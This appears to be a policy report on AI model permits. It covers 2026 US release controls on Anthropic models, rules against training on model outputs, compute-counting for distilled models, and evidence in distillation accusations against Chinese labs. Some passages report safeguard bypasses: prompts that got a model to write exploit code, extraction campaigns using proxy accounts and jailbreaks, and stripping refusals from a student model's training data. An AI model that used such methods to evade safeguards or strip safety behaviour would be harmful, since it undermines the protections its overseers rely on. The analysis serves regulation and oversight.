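Anthropic offers one underlying model on two sets of terms, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. On Fable, classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous hacking work. They block plainly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, as a deliberate margin, some that are probably innocent. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

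Glasswing status therefore changes what the model will help with, but partners still have to decide which tools to connect. At the end of August, Anthropic was still drafting guidance on safe practice for Mythos partners, more than two months after the first partners got access. A permit should set the rules on tools before users get access.

For biological work, the permit holder has to check institutions as well as individuals. Anthropic already verifies principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, for an offer of free accounts to 10,000 scientists, and lets them add their teams. A permit could similarly make principal investigators responsible for their teams' use of biological design software. But a tool that could help someone make a pathogen needs a much stricter identity check than a free account does, and the institution would also have to state what the project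 was and who would handle the designs.

### The US controls on model release in 2026

In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), issued on 2 June, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. The order says that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

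Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national in any country, including its own employees, access to either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

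Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A condition on users can become a total ban if the permit holder has no identity checks in place when the condition takes effect.

The legal basis was also untested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the missing power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

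On 26 June, a further letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable remained unavailable. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, after telling officials of their participation. OpenAI had planned an open launch. It received clearance for one on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

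Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Lutnick's letter records three commitments: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

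Anthropic published fuller terms, in which it promised to give designated officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

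The published conditions covered who could use the models, which requests the models would answer and what Anthropic had to report. None named a tool, but a tool condition could still exist because the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

The voluntary scheme became final on 3 August, but the White House did not release the document, its test measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product is unlikely to refuse a request. That fairly describes the pressure on OpenAI in June. But the arrangement lacks most of what makes a permit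 useful, including written conditions that a holder can follow and a court can review.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House at the end of September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for internal controls to stop models from hacking technical systems, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. The hacking controls come closer to a tool condition, since they concern which systems a model may get into. The White House announced no means of enforcing the commitment.

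### What defenders and researchers lose

Defenders have to find a security flaw before they can fix it, so their requests to a model look much like an attacker's. The June order cut off both groups' access to Fable for 18 days. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the order took a good tool from defenders and did little to hinder attackers.

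Fable returned with a new classifier that flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected it to make defensive work with Fable harder still. Vetted access can give defenders those abilities back, but large organisations find it easier to get. The June executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need help with AI-enabled defence, and few of them have staff to spare for an application. They also would not know what to put in it, because the criteria for choosing the approved organisations were never published, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes.

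Restricting tools would often hinder defenders less than restricting users. A hospital technician can check the hospital's own software in a sealed environment and lose little without open internet access. Researchers who test live systems would lose more. So would those who measure what an attacker could do with a model, because a sealed test may understate the model's abilities. Both groups of researchers need vetted access with a written scope and a live monitor.

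Isolation has a serious gap, however, because a user can copy exploit code out of the sandbox and run it by hand. If a model's written answers are dangerous in themselves, the regulator still needs classifiers or vetting, which will place some burden on defenders. The regulator can reduce that burden by publishing the criteria for vetted status, deciding applications within a fixed time and hearing appeals. A national cybersecurity agency or a trade association could vouch for small organisations that can't manage an application alone. The permit should also let the regulator suspend one tool without withdrawing the whole model, so that a flaw in the browser's safeguards doesn't stop a hospital from checking its own code.

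## Wording a rule against training on model outputs

Users who copy a model's answers out of a sandbox can train another model on them. The holder of an old model can also use its answers to train a successor that no regulator has tested. A permit can forbid such training, allow it on conditions, or count the original model's training compute towards the new model's total. The choice depends on how much the new model learns from the original, and on whether it also learns the original's safe behaviour.

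### What a student learns

Two experiments from early 2025 tested student models on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) used just 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model.

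| Student's parameters | Teacher | Examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 55.5% | 79.8% |
| 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 28.9% | 79.8% |
| 32 billion | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. That version scored 47.0%, so learning from R1 raised the score by about 25 points more than practice alone. The student in the *s1* experiment scored 26.7% before training. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering, so an inference cap on the student would have reduced the gain.

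The *s1* training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the number of chips the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Using 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the score by only one problem out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the student already had most of the knowledge from its original training, and that the examples taught it to apply that knowledge at length.

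The number of examples is therefore a poor basis for a rule. An inference cap doesn't help much either. If each worked solution took 5,000 tokens, the teacher model generated 5 million tokens for *s1*, or one five-hundredth of the proposed cap of 2.5 billion tokens per task. At the same length, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would have taken 4 billion tokens, so the cap would restrict a large distillation project but not a small one with well-chosen examples.

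### Where students fall short, and what happens to safeguards

A model trained on another model's outputs can imitate its style more closely than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open-weight models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the models barely improved unless the training examples covered similar questions. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding examples.

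Those models were much weaker than the ones in the AIME experiments, and they learned from short answers, not long worked solutions. But DeepSeek's smallest student shows that size still matters, so a regulator can't infer a student's abilities from its teacher's scores.

Distillation transfers safeguards less reliably than mathematical ability. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that a student distilled from R1 was less safe than a model of the same size and family that had gone through ordinary safety training. R1 itself has weak safeguards, so this result doesn't show what a student would learn from a teacher with stronger ones. But a student learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals, and a developer who wants a compliant student can delete them. The classifiers that check requests to Claude Fable 5 are separate software, so a student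 trained on Fable's answers would not have them.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado lists three dangers of hostile distillation, one of which is that the student model may keep the teacher's capabilities but lose its guardrails. Classifiers give some protection because they keep the teacher's most dangerous answers from reaching the person collecting data. But they can't stop a student model from learning to program well on harmless tasks and then using that skill to attack a network.

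Unwanted traits can also pass through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate only lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model, as is usual when a company distils its own models. A rule that bans only dangerous-looking outputs from training data would miss this, so the regulator has to know where the data came from and test the student.

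### Four kinds of existing rule

Company terms and model licences have dealt with training on outputs for several years, and their wording falls into four groups.

The early licences for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, came close to a full ban. Under the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences, users could not use the outputs to improve any large language model except Llama and models derived from it.

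The large closed-model companies instead ban using their services to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use outputs to develop models that compete with its products and services. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* contains the same ban but allows a "Permitted Exception". In 2025 that exception covered fine-tuning within OpenAI's own service, and models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute or sell those models. For consumers, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid extracting outputs automatically as well as using them to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 barred customers from using its services to train competing models without its approval, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar rule.

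"Compete" is vague here. OpenAI sells a general assistant, programming tools and much else, so almost any general model could count as a competitor. It's harder to say whether a school's tutoring model would count.

With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta began letting users train other models on the model's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Google's terms for its early open-weight Gemma models place more conditions on the trained model. A model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly counts as a derivative of Gemma, so anyone who distributes it must pass on Google's restrictions on use. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, so people could dispute whether a model trained on a mixture of Gemma's outputs and other data counts as a derivative.

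DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and explicitly allowed users to distil it. The student models that DeepSeek built from Llama models still carry Meta's licence, because a student can be bound by the licence terms of its base model as well as those of its teacher.

| Type of rule | Examples | Main weakness as a permit condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Blocks harmless students, but lets Llama itself be improved |
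| Ban on competitors only | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini API | Leaves the owner free to distil its own model |
| Duties that pass to the student | Llama 3.1, early Gemma models | Each new developer has to learn of the duties and obey them |
| Free use | DeepSeek-R1 | No control over successors |

Companies revise these terms often, so a drafter borrowing the wording should check the live versions.

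Congress has considered writing such terms into federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), in the version offered as an amendment in June, defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to train or improve another model. The person must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that specifically prohibit such training. Training that the model's owner has authorised is exempt. This exemption suits a law against theft, but a permit authority also has to worry about training that the owner authorised or carried out itself.

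### Counting the teacher's compute instead

A regulator could leave distillation lawful but prevent developers from using it to stay below a training compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation among the compute-intensive methods that raise a model's capabilities outside ordinary pre-training and post-training. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* defines a distilled model's training compute to include the compute used to train both the student and the larger model that supplied its data.

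Suppose the holder of the model in the earlier examples uses it to train a student with 10 billion active parameters. The teacher writes 20 trillion tokens, and the holder keeps the best tenth for training. With the two rules of thumb from earlier:

teacher's original training = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

writing the outputs = 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

training the student = 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

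| Counting rule | What counts | Student's total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| New York's current law | The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| EU guidelines, unpublished outputs | The student's training and all the outputs | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Aguirre | The student's training, all the outputs and the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10^25 |

With a permit threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the student model needs a permit only under Aguirre's rule. Under New York's rule, its counted compute is about 1% of the threshold. Aguirre's rule also counts the whole model family's compute toward any model distilled from the student, so a holder who keeps distilling must eventually exceed the threshold.

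#### The EU's halfway position

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the EU's method. They don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider must count the compute used to generate any training data that isn't publicly accessible, including rejected samples. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100.

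The provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher. It also doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which it may be unable to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this second exemption would reduce the student's total in the example from 4.1 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if the holder first posted the 20 trillion tokens on an open website. A permit that copies the exemption should not apply it to data that the trainer arranged to publish.

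The guidelines also do little about small, well-chosen training sets. Generating 5 million tokens with the example model takes 10^18 FLOP, which is negligible compared with any threshold. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model. The *s1* run used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, even if the chips ran at peak speed throughout.

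Like Aguirre, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models used for distillation. It attributes the same position to the Commission's earlier draft. The final text of July 2025 dropped that position. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on this subject, so a drafter should check whether the Commission has revised the text.

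#### The clause New York removed

New York first tried to cover distilled models by definition. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model could be either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as:

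> any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities (paraphrased)

That wording was better than a plain compute count because it did not count a spam filter trained on a frontier model's answers as a frontier model. But it excluded a successor as large as its teacher, and a student that learned by reinforcement from the teacher's scores. The teacher also had to meet the 10^26 test, so students of a distilled model were not covered. And the $5 million floor was far too high to cover fine-tuning like that in *s1*, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour.

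The amended law dropped the clause, as Cooley confirms. The current definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, like California's, counts compute used for later fine-tuning, so the total for a student fine-tuned from an existing base model includes the base's compute but not the teacher's. The 2025 bill had also required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could be run with more computing power, or used to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The current list of topics for a developer's safety framework contains neither test.

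#### What counting can't do

A count determines which students need a permit, but it is a poor measure of what they can do. Aguirre's rule would assign the same count to a spam filter and a general model distilled from the same 10^26 FLOP teacher. Outsiders also may not know the teacher's training compute. When a company modifies a model without knowing its original compute, the EU guidelines substitute a fixed figure based on the legal thresholds. A permit rule could likewise treat a teacher whose compute is undisclosed as being at the threshold unless the developer shows otherwise.

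Counting works best alongside a duty to get approval. Counting makes it harder to split one large project among several small models, and approval lets the regulator test the resulting model.

### A sample clause

The following condition assumes a single closed model whose holder deals directly with its customers.

> (1) The holder shall not train any model on the permitted model's outputs, including a new version of the permitted model, without the authority's written approval, and shall put the same rule in its contracts with users. (2) Outputs include text, code, reasoning, scores and choices between answers, whether or not anyone has edited them. Training includes using outputs to set a model's parameters or to select other training data. (3) The following need no approval: (a) training a model that only labels, ranks or retrieves material, if nobody uses it to train another model; (b)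 research, if the researcher notifies the authority and the trained parameters stay within the institution; (c) training on public material, unless the trainer knew that it came mainly from the permitted model or arranged its publication. (4) An applicant for approval shall count the permitted model's training compute, and the compute used to generate all outputs for the model trained on them (the student), as part of the student's training compute. The authority shall test the student with the tools and inference budgets it will have in use, and shall decide within 30 days of receiving it.

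The 30-day period is a judgement. A regulator that can't run its tests in that time should ask for more staff before requesting an extension.

### Five test cases

| Case | Typical ban on competitors | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| A company distils its own model | Doesn't apply | Needs approval |
| A university trains a student for a study | Depends on whether the student competes | Allowed with notice, if the parameters stay inside |
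| A customer trains a narrow classifier | OpenAI allowed it for the customer's own use in 2025 | Allowed, including for sale |
| A rival trains a general model | Forbidden | Needs approval |
| A developer picks up AI text from the public web | Usually doesn't reach a developer who never accepted the terms | Allowed, unless the developer knew or arranged it |

**Training on the outputs of a company's own model** is the most important case for a grandfathered permit. The permit holder has unlimited access to the teacher model, can see its hidden reasoning and breaks nobody's terms of use. Clause 1 mentions new versions because the holder could otherwise keep training the old model on its own outputs and call the result an update. The European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue but each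 step doesn't need approval. Most of these student models will be smaller, cheaper versions for everyday use. The authority could approve them as a class if they score below the teacher on dangerous tasks and refuse harmful requests at least as reliably.

In the university study, Muennighoff and colleagues published their student model, its training data and their code, which let other researchers check and extend the work. Under clause 3(b), they could publish the findings and the data but would need approval to release the model's parameters. Anyone who then knowingly trained a model on the published data would also need approval or an exemption. These requirements would hinder research. The authority should normally grant approval for a student model as weak as the one in *s1* was by later standards.

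Suppose a shop uses the permitted model to label 50,000 customer emails and trains a small model to sort new ones. This should not concern a regulator, and there is no safety reason to stop the shop from selling the sorter, although OpenAI's 2025 exception prohibited such sales. The exemption is limited because a model that ranks answers can be used as a judge in training a general model, which would indirectly pass on the permitted model's preferences. The exemption also excludes narrow generative models. A small model that designs proteins, for example, still needs approval because it may be more dangerous than a general chatbot.

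For the rival's general model, the sample clause mainly changes who decides whether it can be trained on the outputs. OpenAI's terms let OpenAI refuse for commercial reasons, whereas the clause has the authority decide based on tests, although the permit holder could still refuse to sell access. The holder's permit can't bind a rival who gets outputs through a third party. The authority could close part of that gap by putting a matching duty in the rival's own permit, if it has one.

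Text from the public web needs a knowledge test because any large collection of recent web pages will contain AI writing, mostly unlabelled. Almost every developer would be in breach without clause 3(c), which also stops a holder from getting around the rule by posting outputs for a partner to download. The exemption doesn't cover a company that later trains an internal assistant on its private archive, including memos its staff drafted with the permitted model. The authority could extend the exemption to ordinary business records that nobody created for training.

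### Competition and research

A company that bans its customers from training competing models on its model's outputs can still use those outputs to train its own next model. If a permit copied the wording of that ban, the state would be enforcing the company's commercial advantage in the name of safety, and the advantage would grow as models became more useful for producing training data.

Companies can fairly reply that they paid for the teacher model and that a distiller gets much of the benefit for very little. Maldonado makes a similar argument about foreign competitors that profit from US research without comparable investment. But this argument is about property and trade, and a regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities would need another reason to treat a rival's student model differently from the owner's. The sample clause covers both, which removes the most obvious unfairness.

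Permit applications can be harder on a start-up with one model and little money than on a large company, which can spread the cost over many products. Counting the teacher model's compute adds to the problem, since a small firm's student model could be assigned a frontier model's total even if training the student took little compute. New York applies many of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A permit authority could follow that example for fees and paperwork, but it should test a small firm's student as carefully as a large firm's, because the harm a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

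Maldonado makes a different objection, that the House bill's definition relies too heavily on terms of service. Those terms vary between companies, change frequently and often forbid things that pose little or no security risk. A company could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. Maldonado would instead define the offence by conduct, as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would exclude distillation itself as a standard research technique.

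That seems right for a law against theft, but it would leave the gap in a permit regime open, because a holder who distils a grandfathered model commits no fraud. A permit has to regulate the technique to some extent, but it can at least use a public definition that companies can't change.

Researchers have the best case against a broad rule. Maldonado asks for explicit safe harbours for academic research, security testing and open-source development. A flat ban on training student models would rule out experiments like the one by Cloud and colleagues, which provide much of the evidence on which traits a student inherits. Clause 3(b) protects such work as long as the parameters stay inside the institution, and the authority can treat security testers the same way. Open-source development is harder to accommodate because its purpose is to publish the parameters, and nobody can recall a student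 model after that. The authority can offer these developers at most a fast decision and published criteria.

Keeping the rule narrow also makes practical sense, because a developer refused access to one teacher model can turn to another, and R1's licence allows anyone to distil it. If a freely available teacher is nearly as good on the tasks that worry the regulator, the condition will inconvenience the permit holder's customers and prevent little. Before writing the condition, the regulator can check this by training a small student model on each teacher's outputs and comparing the students' scores.

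## Finding out whether a model was trained on another's outputs

A rule against training on a model's outputs is hard to enforce because the resulting model carries no label identifying whose outputs it was trained on. Between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused a growing number of Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. These disputes are the best available guide to what an investigator can find out, but most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused and have published only part of it.

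### Collection, use and effect

An accusation of distillation usually combines three claims: that someone collected the teacher's outputs, that a developer trained a student on them, and that this training accounts for the student's ability. Strong evidence for one claim may not prove the others.

The company that runs the teacher model can often show from its own logs that someone collected the model's outputs. It has more trouble showing that they were used for training, because the training happens in someone else's data centre. To show that the outputs affected the student model, an investigator has to compare it with the same model trained without them. DeepSeek came close to this when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model both with and without R1 as a teacher. Outsiders rarely have the base model and the data they would need to do the same.

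A company that collects a rival model's outputs doesn't always train on them, and training on them doesn't always make its own model more capable. It may query the rival's model to compare it with its own product and then throw the answers away. It may also train on the answers and gain little, as Gudibande and colleagues found when they trained small models to imitate ChatGPT.

The sample clause forbids unapproved training on another model's outputs whether or not the student model benefits, so a regulator can establish a breach without proving a benefit. The regulator still needs to know how much more capable the training has made the student.

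A student model's behaviour cannot show whether the teacher model's owner gave permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), but both use the same training technique. An investigator who finds clear traces of a teacher still has to check who was allowed to use it.

### OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek

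In 2024, security researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising its concerns privately soon afterwards, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

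OpenAI gave more detail in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House select committee on China, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI claimed that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically for distillation.

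Code written for that purpose is better evidence than heavy traffic because it shows what the collector meant to do. But neither claim shows which outputs were used to train R1 or how much R1 gained from them. DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The News.

In written testimony to the same committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve the model. That description is consistent with the accusation but does not prove it, because external data could also come from the public web, a data vendor or a model whose licence permits distillation.

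Mahmood adds that Google, Anthropic and xAI have all accused Chinese companies of similar attacks. Google's threat intelligence group published a report on adversarial distillation in early 2026. Reports like this can show that someone tried to collect a provider's outputs, but the provider needs other evidence to show what happened to them afterwards.

### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent.

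| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What the requests sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Agentic coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
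| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that would pass censorship | Metadata that led to specific researchers |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total. Its campaign could still do harm, because 150,000 exchanges is 150 times the number of worked solutions that Muennighoff and colleagues used for *s1*.

The evidence that outputs were collected is fairly detailed. Anthropic expressed high confidence in every attribution and said that industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. But it did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check how it matched accounts to researchers.

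The evidence that Claude's outputs were used for training is most persuasive in MiniMax's case. Anthropic spotted the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that only wanted to compare products would have little reason to make 13 million exchanges. Training is therefore the most likely explanation, though this is still an inference.

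The content of DeepSeek's requests also suggests that it used the outputs for training. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete, which would produce worked solutions for a student model. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward a student model for good answers, so a campaign may transfer ability without copying any of the teacher model's prose.

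Anthropic did not measure the effect on any of the three companies' models, but it claimed that rapid progress at these labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also used the disclosure to support export controls on AI chips, which it already favoured. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

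### Accusations from April to September 2026

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the accusation could complicate President Trump's planned visit to Beijing.

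In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and said it matched leading Western models such as Claude Fable 5. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Moonshot was immediately accused of distilling Western models. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence, and some cited the model's technical innovations. Those innovations don't settle the matter, since a developer can innovate and distil at the same time, but a strong score alone isn't evidence of copying.

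#### The joint advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation about K3 official. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. It also makes specific claims about how the outputs were used, for example that DeepSeek's campaigns helped to train R1 and V3.

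Release dates are a useful check on such claims. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek campaign targeted Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others. All four came out after the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025), so their outputs can only have gone into later versions. The advisory also names several GPT-4 variants, some of which are old enough that their outputs could have been used to train the originals.

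According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been available for a few weeks at most when Moonshot released K3 in July. That left little time to collect and use its outputs, though fine-tuning on a small set of examples can be quick. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes Moonshot collecting mainly from Claude's Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. The agencies may have other evidence, but Anthropic's report doesn't corroborate their claim that Moonshot used Fable.

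The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the government directed them.

#### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic's threat report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It gives totals for five of them, but these cover different periods, so daily averages make a better comparison.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What Anthropic says about training |
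|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | The company extracted Claude's reasoning to train its models |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | The company built a similar extraction process |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | The company "likely" used the outputs throughout its training |
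| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | The company used Claude to improve data for future models |

Alibaba's total is about five times the figure in the June letter, although the periods overlap. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. Traffic may have surged in the summer, or Anthropic may have later linked older accounts to Alibaba.

These figures are also not counts of training examples. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for help with its research and internal software. Some of the accounts linked to Alibaba carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well, so it is harder to tell how much of the traffic belonged to each company.

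Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, then showed the customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges, but may not have added all of them to a training set.

The SenseTime case provides the clearest evidence that a developer trained on another model's outputs. Anthropic found that SenseTime's training material included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, and that SenseTime had used Claude to write the distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If that account is right, Anthropic's logs contain a record of the training itself, which a provider would not normally see. The case also shows that a developer may get a model's outputs from a vendor, without ever opening an account with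 the model's provider to collect them.

In MiniMax's case, the report describes a shell company that resells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training. The arrangement is suspicious, but MiniMax could also run a reseller to make money, so owning the company doesn't prove that MiniMax trained on the conversations.

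On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models and linked a core group of the accounts involved to Moonshot. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the accusation as part of rising tension between Washington and Beijing. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to people associated with Moonshot.

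#### How the accused have replied

Most public replies have come from Chinese officials and commentators. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described the US claims as "groundless and legally unsound".

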